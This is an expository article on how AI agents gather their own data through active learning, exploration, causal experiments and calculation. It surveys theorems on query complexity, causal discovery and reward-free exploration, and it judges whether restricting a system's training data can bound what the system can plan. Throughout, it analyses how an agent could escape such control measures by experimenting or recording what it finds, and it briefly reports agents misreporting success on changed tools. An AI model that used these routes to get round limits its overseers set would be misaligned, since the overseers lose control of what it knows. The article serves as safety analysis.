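# Agents that gather their own data through exploration and experimentation

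## What it means for an agent to gather its own data

The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in artificial intelligence (AI) as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to change how it acts. Examples include robots, game-playing programs and newer systems in which a language model browses the web or runs code. An agent's next observation depends partly on its last action, so the agent partly selects its own training signal. A training signal is any information that changes what a system knows or does, such as labels, rewards, observations or test results.

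In much of machine learning, developers assemble a dataset and the system adjusts its internal parameters (its weights) to fit it. Such a system is a passive learner, because nothing it does while learning changes what the dataset contains. Sutton makes a similar distinction in the lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*. He counts an agent's ordinary sensing and acting as experience, and says that supervised learning, in which a system fits labelled examples, involves no experience.

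### The argument that data sets a planner's reach

The difference between passive learners and agents that gather their own data matters to anyone who hopes to keep an AI system within limits, because one method, input restriction, works best on passive learners. Input restriction means limiting what a system can know by limiting the data, tools and environments it receives. One form is data filtering, which removes documents on a chosen subject before training. To plan in a subject, a system needs a world model, the part that predicts what will follow from a situation and an action. Suppose one general learning procedure can build such a model for any subject, as long as it has data on that subject. The data then determine the planner's reach, which is the range of subjects about which the system can plan effectively. A system with data only on bridges, for example, could plan effectively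 only about bridges. If designers choose the data, they can therefore bound a very capable system without weakening its learning procedure.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that people can know the scope of a deep neural network's knowledge even if they may never be able to read how the network stores it. Information absent from a system's inputs "in both training and use" will be absent from its state and outputs, so the system cannot perform tasks that need that information. A system can infer some of what its inputs leave out, but only within limits. Nobody could infer a Wikipedia article, for example, from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. The same limit applies to groups of cooperating components, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components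 encode their messages.

The objection to Drexler's principle is that an agent that acts also produces data. It can open a page its designers never collected, or run a test whose result nobody had recorded. Strictly speaking, the principle still holds, because Drexler's wording covers inputs in use, such as a thermometer reading, as well as inputs in training. But we can't conclude that the designers chose the inputs just because they chose the dataset.

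Drexler partly answers this by pointing out that the distinct role of memory in digital systems lets developers separate performing a task from accumulating what was learned from it. He also expects them to pool data from many copies of a system, train an upgraded version centrally and test it before deployment. Experience would then change the weights only through a process that people control. That process provides less control over an agent that writes notes and consults them later the same day. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a growing role for this general kind of learning, which happens while people are using the model.

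### Four sources of signal beyond the dataset

An agent can gather data by asking for it, as in active learning, where the system chooses which question to ask or which example to have labelled. A program that sorts X-rays might send a radiologist the one image it classifies with the least confidence, instead of the next thousand in order. The designers supply the images and someone who can answer, and by asking, the agent can learn only what that person knows and is willing to share.

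An agent can also gather data by acting, as when a robot turns a corner and sees a room that nobody photographed for it. Exploration means acting to find something out rather than to collect a known reward. The designers supply a set of possible actions, an environment in which those actions have effects, and usually a reward. The reward may be intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it for itself. Curiosity algorithms, for example, have the agent reward itself for finding novelty or reducing its own uncertainty.

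Sometimes an agent can't learn what it needs by observation alone and has to intervene, which means setting a variable and observing what follows. Imagine a clock shop in which every long pendulum also carries a heavy weight. Someone could film the shop for a year without learning whether length or weight slows the swing, because the two always vary together. Hanging one of the heavy weights on a short rod would show which one does in a minute. To let an agent intervene, its designers must give it control over the variable and an instrument that measures the result.

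The remaining source is calculation, which lets the agent draw new conclusions from what it already holds, without outside input. The LessWrong wiki entry *epistemic exclusion* discusses a hypothetical AI that does not model one chosen part of reality, such as a good mathematician that never knows whether 333 is a prime number. But the digits of 333 add up to 9, so the standard test for divisibility by nine shows that it is not prime, and so does multiplying 3 by 111. Most facts connect to many others in this way. The entry allows that a practical exclusion might not require total ignorance.

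For calculation, the designers supply starting facts and rules of inference. For hard problems they also need a verifier, a procedure for determining whether an attempt succeeded, such as running code or checking a proof. Mathematics and programming have good verifiers, but most office work does not. *Echo* (2026), a paper on agents in digital workspaces, describes the lack of any automatic way to check whether an agent made the change the task required. Experiments fall somewhere in between. An agent can check a prediction about a measurement against the next reading without a separate verifier, but this doesn't show whether it was measuring anything worth knowing.

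### A withheld law, recovered with a string and a clock

Suppose a system's training data contain no text about pendulums. Its designers give it a weight on a string, a clock, and a motor that changes the string's length. The system sets the length to 0.25 m, times small swings, and finds that the period, the time for one full swing back and forth, is about 1.0 s. At 1 m the period is about 2.0 s. Quadrupling the length doubled the period, which suggests that the period grows as the square root of the length, or T = k√L, with k about 2.0 when T is in seconds and L in metres.

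Two measurements cannot establish the square-root rule, because the straight line T = 0.67 + 1.33L passes through the same two points. But an agent that picks its next length can pick one where the two rules disagree by a lot. At 2.25 m, the square-root rule predicts 3.0 s and the straight line predicts about 3.7 s. The agent lets out the string and measures 3.0 s, which rules out the straight line. A passive learner with only the swings recorded at 0.25 m and 1 m could not have chosen between the two rules.

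So the agent has recovered the withheld law, or most of it. The textbook form is T = 2π√(L/g), where g, the strength of gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Experiments in a single room yield 2π/√g as one number, roughly 2.0, with no sign that gravity has anything to do with it. Nor will the agent find out that the rule holds only for small swings unless it tries large ones. (At 60 degrees to either side the period is about 7 per cent longer.)

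To discover by experiment how a pendulum's period depends on its length, an agent needs a clock, a pendulum, and the idea of varying the length. Designers can withhold the clock and the pendulum, but it is harder to identify where the idea comes from. If the agent's only control is a motor that changes the length, it will vary the length just by acting at random. Otherwise, the idea might come from general reading about how experiments work or from earlier practice with springs and ramps, and deleting every document about pendulums would remove neither source. An agent that knows Newtonian mechanics can also derive the law without an experiment. It can write down the equation for a small swing angle θ, which is Lθ″ = −gθ (where θ″ is the angle's acceleration), and read the period off the solution. To prevent this, the designers would have to withhold mechanics, which they probably wanted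 the agent to know.

The pendulum example makes experiment look more effective than it often is, because pendulums are cheap, quick and consistent, and one variable explains nearly all of their behavior. Drexler's Wikipedia article is the opposite extreme. An agent can't discover the date of a battle or the name of a street by experiment, so it has to reach a record or a person who knows. Restricting information should therefore work better for arbitrary particulars than for regularities that an agent could observe in any well-equipped room.

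### The case for exploration as part of all learning

The researchers who have argued hardest for self-gathered data want it because it takes a system beyond what people gave it, which is also what worries those who would restrict it. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that every kind of learning faces the problem of what data to learn from, not only reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Any finite dataset is incomplete, and it stays the same while the world changes. They say a fixed simulator has the same defect, because exploring inside it changes only the order and frequency of experiences it could already produce. They therefore separate prioritised training, which picks the most informative items from data already in hand, from active collection, which gets data that nobody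 had. Standard active learning counts as prioritised training, because the examples already exist and only the labels are missing.

This result supports input restriction, perhaps more than Jiang and colleagues intended. If exploration inside a fixed simulator cannot get beyond what the simulator can express, then designers who keep an agent there have bounded it. But the bound includes everything the simulator can express, which may be much more than the designers have considered.

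Acting does not guarantee learning either. Jiang and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon, visits Amazon more often, retrains on the pages it collected there, gets better at Amazon, and in the end never visits another shop. They call this the bootstrap problem. Write θ for the system's parameters, D(θ) for the data it gathers while running with them, and ℓ for the error it is trying to reduce. The system is stuck at any setting θ* for which

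θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z, θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

In words, the current parameters are already the best possible fit to the data that those same parameters produce, so retraining changes nothing.

Their remedy is to search over possible tasks, scoring each on how much the present agent could learn from it. The score includes a bonus for being unlike the best tasks found so far and a penalty for distance from a set of seed tasks that people chose. Without the seeds, they expect mostly malformed or pointless tasks. In *Software²*, a solo 2023 essay for general readers in The Gradient, Minqi Jiang adds that designers could write the high-level specification of what to search and revise it when learning stalls. So even the most open-ended scheme on offer starts from something people supplied. Jiang calls it an open question how tightly that starting point should constrain the search.

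The 2022 paper's strongest claim, that increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if open-ended exploration drives it, rests largely on a definition. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term for systems that keep improving relative to others, and The Gradient essay says that a system without continual exploration does not qualify "by definition". The paper argues for a position and reports no experiments of its own. A weaker claim holds regardless of the definition, namely that a learner that never receives new data will eventually stop improving and go out of date.

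Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, and they predict that it will far exceed the human-written data used to train today's systems. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that no human has made. Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. They add that an agent that learned to reason from the writings of a thousand years ago might explain physical events in theistic terms, and one that learned from the writings of three hundred years ago might explain them in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of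 thinking by testing hypotheses against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that cannot do the same will only repeat what people already believe.

AlphaProof is strong evidence for one of the four sources, calculation with a verifier, but little evidence for the other three, because each correct proof followed from axioms and rules that people had supplied. The same is true of AlphaZero, the board-game program that Silver and Sutton credit with discovering fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go. AlphaZero does support the worry about simulators, since the rules of chess fit on a page and their consequences still surprised grandmasters. For the messier world outside simulators, the essay offers proposals, such as a health assistant with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this type never moved from simulators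 with precisely defined rewards to open-ended reality. They also concede that physical experience, such as a drug trial, takes time, which they think may act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

Silver has since founded a company on this premise. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement from its investor Sequoia, that the company aims to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. This is only a stated intention, and Sequoia has an interest in promoting the company. If such a system did work, its designers would have no text corpus to filter and could restrict it only through its environment, actions and rewards.

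### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theorems can establish how many questions or experiments a learner needs, or that observation alone can never distinguish two explanations. They hold whenever their assumptions do, but a robot in a kitchen may not meet those assumptions. In a simulated world, researchers can run the same agent with and without exploration to isolate the effect of exploring. But people wrote the rules of that world, and the agent can discover only what those rules allow.

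A language model that improves after training on data it generated may have learned something new, or it may have become better at using what it had already learned from billions of pages of human text. A higher test score is consistent with either explanation.

Studies of deployed agents involve real users and real change, but researchers have less control because people correct the system and software updates arrive midway. These studies matter here because the data an agent has gathered can become outdated. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' software tools without notice. Agents with stored experience then failed most of their tasks, while agents without it mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated a call that used to work and reported success. An agent's record of what it has found out is therefore a poor guide to what it now knows.

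A case report from an automated laboratory can prove that something is possible with a single real discovery. But it gives little evidence of how often such attempts fail, and it takes careful reading to work out which steps people performed. Studies that withhold knowledge from a model bear most directly on input restriction. If the model cannot answer questions on the withheld subject, the filter worked on it as a passive learner. To test whether the restriction would also hold for an agent, researchers have to give the same model the means to experiment, such as a string and a clock, and see whether it learns the subject anyway.

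## Theorems on what a learner gains by choosing its questions and experiments

Computer scientists and philosophers have proved how much a learner can gain by choosing what it observes. Choosing can cut the number of attempts from a million to about twenty, or it can gain the learner nothing. The gain depends on what the learner may choose (a question, an experiment or a whole sequence of actions) and on how much each answer rules out.

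### Choosing which examples to label

Suppose a workshop has 1,000 glass rods, laid out from thinnest to thickest. Every rod above some unknown thickness holds a certain weight, and every thinner one snaps. Testing a rod gives its label, "holds" or "snaps". A learner that chooses which rods to test can find where they change from snapping to holding by testing the middle rod, setting aside the half that the result settles, and repeating with the rest. The change could fall in 1,001 places, counting both ends of the row. Ten tests are enough, because they can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 places. A learner that receives labels in random order needs about 667 on average, because it has to wait until both rods next to the change have come up.

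Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives the general result for thresholds like this one. To get at most a fraction ε of cases wrong, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels if the cases are picked at random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it chooses which cases to have labeled. If ε is one in a million, that is roughly a million labels versus about 20.

These figures assume that some rule of the expected kind fits every label. In the workshop, one false result on the first rod would permanently send the search into the wrong half. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) drops this assumption. Its method never needs more labels than the usual bound for random examples, and for some kinds of rule it needs exponentially fewer.

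Choosing its tests sometimes gains a learner almost nothing. Suppose a manufacturing flaw makes rods snap only within a band of ten neighbouring thicknesses, and the band could sit in any of 100 separate places. Each rod that holds rules out only one place, so the learner may have to test nearly 100 rods before it finds a weak one, however it picks them, and random testing takes a number of the same order. Dasgupta proves this for intervals on a line, and for straight lines that divide points on a circle into two classes when the line cuts off only a small arc. Choosing helps much more when the band is wide. If a quarter of the rods are weak, random tests find one after about four tries, and two binary searches then locate the band's edges.

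Dasgupta measures the difference with a number ρ, the splitting index. The index is based on all pairs of candidate rules that disagree on more than a share ε of cases. A good question eliminates at least a fraction ρ of those pairs whichever answer comes back, by ruling out one or both rules in each pair. If no better questions are available, some rules take at least about 1/ρ labels to learn. A general method, too slow to run in practice, needs about d/ρ labels, where d measures how flexible the class of rules is. The index is 1/2 for the threshold but falls to ε for the narrow band, so the learner again needs 1/ε labels.

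Good questions may also exist but be hard to find. In another of Dasgupta's examples, nearly all the data are of the hard kind, but a small share τ comes from a second source whose examples split the candidate rules evenly. By asking about those examples, the learner can repeatedly halve the candidates and learn where to look in the first source, so it again needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. But this works only if its pool holds on the order of 1/τ unlabelled examples. A designer who removes a few unusual examples from the pool could therefore remove most of the benefit of choosing, at least for a learner that can't collect more.

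Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against overinterpreting the negative results. They prove that choosing helps in the limit, often exponentially, in many cases where researchers generally believed it did not. The rod example suggests how this can be consistent with the negative results. For any particular band, finding the first weak rod takes a fixed number of tests, and each further gain in accuracy then takes few more. If no rod is weak, a learner that guesses so at the start is already right and needs the 100 tests only to be sure.

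### Learning a machine by pressing its buttons

In the rod example, a passive learner lacks labels. In other problems, a passive learner can have plenty of data and still fail because finding the answer would take too much computation. The standard example is learning a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads symbols one at a time, moves between states with each symbol, and accepts or rejects the finished sequence.

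A simple example is a closed box with a lamp and two buttons, a and b. The lamp is off at first. Button b switches it on or off, and button a does nothing, so the box has two states. The learner can't see inside, but it can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, it resets the box, presses any sequence of buttons and looks at the lamp. In an equivalence query, it draws a diagram of how it thinks the box works and shows it to a teacher, who either confirms the diagram or supplies a counterexample, a sequence on which the diagram and the box differ.

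In 1987 Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, published an algorithm named L* that learns any such machine from these two kinds of question. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, present a version that keeps two lists. One holds sequences that lead to the states found so far, and the other holds test sequences that tell those states apart. Both begin with only the empty sequence, which means pressing nothing. On the two-state box the algorithm goes like this:

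1. The learner presses nothing. The lamp is off, and this is the first state.
2. It resets the box and presses a. The lamp is off, so a seems to lead back to the first state.
3. It resets and presses b. The lamp is on, which matches no known state, so the learner adds a second one.
4. It tries both buttons from the second state. The sequence ba leaves the lamp on, which matches the second state, and bb leaves it off, which matches the first.
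5. Every button now leads from a known state to a known state. The learner draws the two-state diagram, and the teacher confirms it.

That took five button sequences and one diagram. For a machine with m states and k buttons, L* needs at most m diagrams and at most m²(1 + k) + m log n sequences, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. For this box, the first term alone comes to 12 sequences.

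Counterexamples become necessary when different states look alike. The University of Oxford notes give an example equivalent to a box whose lamp is on only after 3, 7, 11 and so on presses of b. One press of either button changes nothing visible, so the learner's first diagram has a single state and a lamp that never lights. The teacher replies with the counterexample bbb. The learner finds that pressing bb lights the lamp after one b but not from the start, so those two states must differ, and it adds bb to its list of tests. Its second diagram is also wrong, and the teacher gives the same counterexample. The third diagram, with four states, is correct.

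Without a teacher, the learner could never be certain it had identified the machine. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out that infinitely many such machines are consistent with the answers to any finite set of membership queries, so the box might always do something new on the next press. A teacher who answers only yes or no isn't much better. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a machine that, like a combination lock, accepts exactly one sequence of n binary symbols. A learner that gets no counterexamples may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions to identify it, or 1,048,575 for a sequence of 20 symbols.

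An agent in a laboratory or on a network seldom has a teacher who can compare a whole diagram with reality. Angluin shows that random tests can replace such a teacher. If a diagram correctly predicts the machine's responses to enough random sequences, it probably approximates the machine well. But this guarantee covers only the kinds of sequence that the random tests produce, and they would usually miss a 20-symbol combination. L* also assumes that the learner can reset the machine before each attempt, although later algorithms don't need this.

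A passive learner would get only a log of random sequences and the lamp's final state after each. Kearns and Valiant prove in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that an algorithm that could learn from such logs in general in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) could also break RSA, a widely used encryption system. This is strong evidence that no efficient method for learning from them exists.

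Kearns and Valiant's argument starts from an eavesdropper, Eve. The encryption rule is public, so Eve can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each pair of coded text and original message is an example of the secret decryption rule, and if Eve could learn that rule from examples, she could read everyone's messages. Decryption is a small, simple computation for anyone who has the key, so the examples follow a compact rule, but Eve can't find it in reasonable time. Kearns and Valiant then show, step by step, that automata of modest size are hard to learn for the same reason. The result holds even for learners that need to do only slightly better than guessing, whatever form their hypotheses take.

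Kearns and Valiant conclude from the contrast with L* that membership queries provably increase a learner's power. The proof depends on the unproven assumption that RSA or one of two related number problems is hard. It also concerns the worst case, so a log from an ordinary vending machine might be easy to learn from. The result still gives designers a reason to treat records of a device and control of the device as different inputs, even if they withhold the manual in both cases.

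Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* proves, under similar assumptions, that membership queries do not make Boolean formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits learnable in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant describe such circuits as a simplified form of neural network. An agent that could feed any input to another network would therefore have no general guarantee of efficiently learning to predict its outputs.

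### Setting variables as well as watching them

Causal knowledge is different, because a passive learner may be unable to acquire it even with unlimited data and computation. Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time and match 80 per cent of the time. X may switch at random while Y copies it with 80 per cent reliability, or Y may switch at random while X copies it with the same reliability. Under either wiring, both lamps are on 40 per cent of the time, both are off 40 per cent, only X is on 10 per cent and only Y is on 10 per cent.

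This is no accident of the numbers. The rules of probability guarantee that

P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y),

where P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given X. Each side is a way of writing the same joint frequencies, so anyone who can fit one wiring to the record can fit the other just as well, and a longer record doesn't help. Extra assumptions, for instance that causes come before their effects, can break the tie if the record includes what they require.

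Suppose the learner now sets X by tossing a coin. If X drives Y, the lamps still match 80 per cent of the time. If Y drives X, the coin replaces Y's influence and the lamps match only half the time. Forty tosses would usually be enough to see the difference. A match rate of one half shows only that X does not drive Y. But the learner recorded the lamps matching 80 per cent of the time before it intervened, so if nothing else drives both, Y must drive X.

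In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012, first presented in 2005), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines count the experiments needed to find every causal relation among N variables. If an experiment randomises one variable in a pair and leaves the other free, it tests the direction of influence. If it leaves both free, it tests whether they are directly linked. If it randomises both, it gives no information about the pair. Each pair needs either one test of direction and one test for a direct link, or two tests of direction, with a different variable randomised each time.

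If the learner may randomise many variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments suffice. With 16 variables, for example, the learner can number them from 0000 to 1111 in binary. In the first experiment it randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on for four experiments. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises only one of the two variables and tests the direction of influence. In a fifth experiment, the learner randomises nothing and tests every pair for a link. It needs this experiment because it randomised variable 1111 in the first four, so it has not yet seen whether anything influences that variable.

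That makes five experiments. A learner that may randomise only one variable at a time can need 15, or N − 1, and Eberhardt and colleagues note that choosing each experiment in the light of the last cannot improve on this in the worst case. For limits in between, where the learner may randomise at most k variables and k is less than N/2, the number is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k.

With 16 variables, this gives 11 experiments for k = 2 and 7 for k = 4. With 1,024 variables, the extremes are 11 and 1,023 experiments.

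Many real systems need fewer experiments, because the worst case requires a direct link between every pair of variables. Passive observation alone can also reveal the direction of some links. If rain and a sprinkler are unrelated and both wet the grass, then on days when the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. When two unrelated variables become related in this way once the learner holds a third fixed, Eberhardt and colleagues identify the third as their common effect.

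Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that the sample is not a biased selection, and that the variables do not form feedback loops. They also assume that the learner knows exactly which variables are independent of which in each experiment, as if it had unlimited data, so one "experiment" in their count might mean thousands of measurements. They call their bounds combinatorial rather than statistical, and say that the statistical issues are critical in practice. For systems with hidden common causes, they only conjecture that N single-variable experiments or 2 log₂(N) larger ones are enough. For 16 variables, that would be 16 single-variable experiments or eight larger ones.

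The theorem also starts from a list of variables that the learner can already measure and adjust. If designers withhold an instrument, they remove a variable from that list, and the agent can't recover its causal role just by experimenting more efficiently on the others. The missing variable may still influence the others as a hidden common cause. An agent that treats its list as complete could then draw false conclusions about subjects the designers meant it to understand.

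### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that keeps making good decisions in a task across a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. This holds regardless of the agent's training or internal design.

For example, a delivery planner might do well in an ordinary year by treating umbrellas as a sign of traffic jams. If a shop gave away free umbrellas on a dry day, the planner would send its vans on pointless detours. To cope with that change, and enough others like it, the planner has to distinguish what causes jams from what merely accompanies them. Richens and Everitt add that an agent can use the resulting causal model to find good policies for any other goal defined over the same variables.

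*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can pursue many different goals, and gives an algorithm for recovering the model from the agent's behavior. In a simple version, a latch opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and the agent chooses whether to aim for at most k openings in the next ten pushes or more than k. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so it prefers "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onward. From this switch, an observer can infer that the agent's choices fit a probability of about 0.7, even if the agent has never reported one. Using more pushes gives a finer estimate.

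Savage's theorem, an older result about rational choice that Richens and colleagues discuss, shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected value under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs might be wrong. In the latch example, by contrast, the agent has to do well in the actual environment, so the recovered probability has to be near the true one.

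An optimal myopic agent, which considers only the immediate result of its next action, is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that it need not know how likely each outcome is. It could learn that the left latch is more likely to open than the right without learning that the left opens on 70 per cent of pushes and the right on 40. Even when a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, it need not exist in a readable form in the agent's weights. Later papers extend the approach to harder conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is a direct successor to *General agents contain world models*, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents related theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

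For input restriction, these theorems support one step in the argument from the first section, that a system cannot plan well across a subject without a model of it. If a restriction prevents an agent from acquiring that model, it also prevents broad competence in the subject. If an agent adapts well in a subject its designers meant to exclude, it must have a model of that subject, but the theorems do not help determine whether the model came from text, inference or the agent's own experiments.

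### Remembering where an attempt failed

In the cases so far, each question or experiment has given a result on its own. Many agents must complete a long series of correct actions before they see any result, and the difference between random behavior and organised exploration is largest in such tasks.

An agent must move through a chain of 20 positions and gets a reward only after the last one. At each position, one of two actions moves it forward and the other ends the attempt. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. An agent that recognises each position when it returns there and remembers which action failed learns the right action at one position from every failed attempt. It can therefore fail at most 20 times, so it succeeds by the 21st attempt. If its first guess at each position is right half the time, it needs 11 attempts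 on average.

The agent does so well because each failure reveals which action was wrong. Angluin's combination lock also has about a million possibilities, but a wrong symbol has no visible effect until the whole combination has been entered, so even a learner with perfect memory can rule out only one combination per attempt. The agent also needs to know which position it is in. If all 20 positions look the same and it doesn't count its steps, it can't match what it has learned to the right position.

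Because nothing in the chain is random, one trial of each action is enough. According to the list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, Koenig and Simmons gave a tight analysis of exploration in such environments in 1993. When the same action can have different results, the agent has to try it repeatedly and decide when it has seen enough. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved that an agent can still get close to the best possible return with resources that grow only polynomially. They also proved that any agent needs at least as many actions as the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long a good policy must run before its average reward settles.

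Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, obtained a similar guarantee with a simpler algorithm and extended it to games against an opponent. Their method is a form of optimism under uncertainty. The agent always keeps a complete model of its environment, though much of the model may be wrong. At first, the model predicts that every action in every state yields the largest possible reward. The agent follows the best plan under this model and replaces the optimistic predictions with what it observes.

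An agent that acts on an optimistic prediction either gets the reward or learns something that improves its model, so it doesn't need to decide separately when to explore. On the 20-step chain, an agent with this method heads for actions it has not tried, because its model predicts the maximum reward for them. It may go back to a position it has already passed and try the other action there. Each such mistake rules out one of the 20 wrong actions, so the limit of 21 attempts still holds.

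The same optimism would lead an agent to try an action that damages the equipment, because the agent rates every untried action as highly as possible. This problem does not arise in the chain, where a failed attempt does no harm and the agent can always start again. The polynomial guarantees also depend on the number of states, and a robot with a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice.

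### Exploring before there is a goal

Once an R-max agent has a plan whose expected reward is close to the highest its model allows, it can leave the rest of the environment unexplored. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) examines what an agent would have to do to prepare for any reward function.

Jin and colleagues' procedure has two phases. In the first, the agent acts for some number of rounds and records what happens, but receives no rewards. In the second, it is given a reward function, possibly one an adversary designed to be as difficult as possible, and must compute a near-optimal plan from its records alone. Jin and colleagues observe that the agent must therefore have visited every "significant" combination of state and action often enough. A combination is significant, roughly, if some way of behaving would reach it with more than negligible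 probability.

In the 20-step chain, an agent gains this broader knowledge by trying all 40 combinations of position and action. Twenty of these end the attempt, so the agent needs 21 attempts, 20 that fail and one that completes the chain. An agent that only has to find the reward at the end needs 11 on average. The ten extra attempts let the first agent meet goals that nobody had specified while it was exploring, such as stopping at position 13.

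In larger environments, the agent needs a way to steer toward what it has not yet learned. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes an algorithm that computes an artificial reward from the agent's remaining uncertainty and plans to collect it. Practical curiosity bonuses rest on a similar idea. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) instead describes an algorithm that reduces the error in the agent's estimates for all policies and reward functions simultaneously. Its bound on the number of rounds improves on that of Jin and colleagues.

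Polynomial bounds can still be enormous. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* gives the cost of one algorithm, for environments that a fixed list of features can describe, as being of the order

d³H⁶ log(1/δ) / ε².

Here d is the number of features, H the number of steps in a round, δ the permitted chance of failure and ε the permitted shortfall in reward. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds, and doubling H multiplies it by 64. With ten features, 20 steps and a shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives more than six trillion rounds even without the logarithmic factor. This is an upper bound for the worst case, so an actual agent might need far fewer, but a polynomial bound does not show that an agent could finish such exploration in a working laboratory.

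The theorems on reward-free exploration show that an agent can explore without a goal, record what it finds, and later use that record for a goal someone else supplies. A designer therefore can't rely on the absence of rewards in some part of the environment to keep the agent ignorant of it. The designer would have to keep the agent from reaching that part or from recording what it finds there.

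## Theoretical limits on what an exploring agent can learn

An agent can learn faster by choosing good questions and experiments, but however well it explores, it cannot discover facts that nothing in its environment depends on. Information theory expresses this limit as a precise bound. Designers who want to keep an agent ignorant of a subject can rely on the bound only if they seal the environment off from outside information, and even then the agent can still work things out by calculation.

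### A bound for sealed environments

A sealed environment receives nothing from outside once the agent has started. Let Z be a fact about the outside world, such as the winner of an election. Let W be the agent's initial weights, E the environment with all its rules and contents, and H everything the agent later experiences, including its own actions. The mutual information I(Z;H) measures, in bits, how much H reduces uncertainty about Z on average. It is zero if H is independent of Z, and one bit if Z is a fair coin toss and H reveals the result.

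In a sealed environment, Z can affect H only through W and E. Someone who already knew W and E would therefore learn nothing more about Z from H, so I(Z;H | W,E) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways of adding up what W, E and H together reveal about Z:

I(Z;W,E) + I(Z;H | W,E) = I(Z;H) + I(Z;W,E | H).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. It follows that

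I(Z;H) ≤ I(Z;W,E).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. The agent's experience can contain no more information about Z than its initial weights and environment did. The same steps give I(Z;W,H) ≤ I(Z;W,E), which also includes what the agent knew at the start. The bound holds for any learning procedure, any amount of computing power and any way of exploring. Drexler expresses the same idea in words with his principle that information absent from a system's inputs will be absent from its state.

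Suppose someone in another building tosses a fair coin after the agent has started. The toss is independent of W and E, so the right-hand side is zero, and the agent will guess correctly half the time however long it explores. Now suppose the toss came first, and a lamp in the environment matches its result with 90 per cent reliability. The lamp carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and an agent that reads it will guess correctly 90 per cent of the time. If nothing else in the environment depends on the toss, no experiment can raise that rate.

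A physics simulator is different, because its programmers wrote facts about real physics into it. An agent can measure the strength of gravity with a simulated pendulum, and if the programmers entered the true value, the agent has learned something about the Earth. If they had picked the value at random, the agent could measure it just as precisely but would learn nothing about the Earth. The agent could not tell from its measurements alone which the programmers had done. The bound includes information whether or not the agent can use it.

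### Learning without new information

The bound applies to facts that could have turned out otherwise. The rules of Go determine the best moves in every position, so once the rules are fixed, the best move carries zero bits of information, even though no human player knows it in most positions. A program that starts with only the rules can become very strong by playing against itself without violating the bound.

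Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same puzzle for chess in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. AlphaZero can run in a closed environment from a short program and finish with megabytes of learned information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Standard information theory implies that it gained almost no information. Finzi and colleagues argue that the theory does not account for this learning because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could have deduced all of this from the rules immediately.

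Their alternative measure depends on how much computing the observer can do. For data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that runs within the limit and minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the program that minimizes the sum, the first term is the *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it. A string of coin tosses also has low epiplexity, because no program does much better than assigning equal probability to every string. Data have high epiplexity when a long program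 predicts them much better than a short one.

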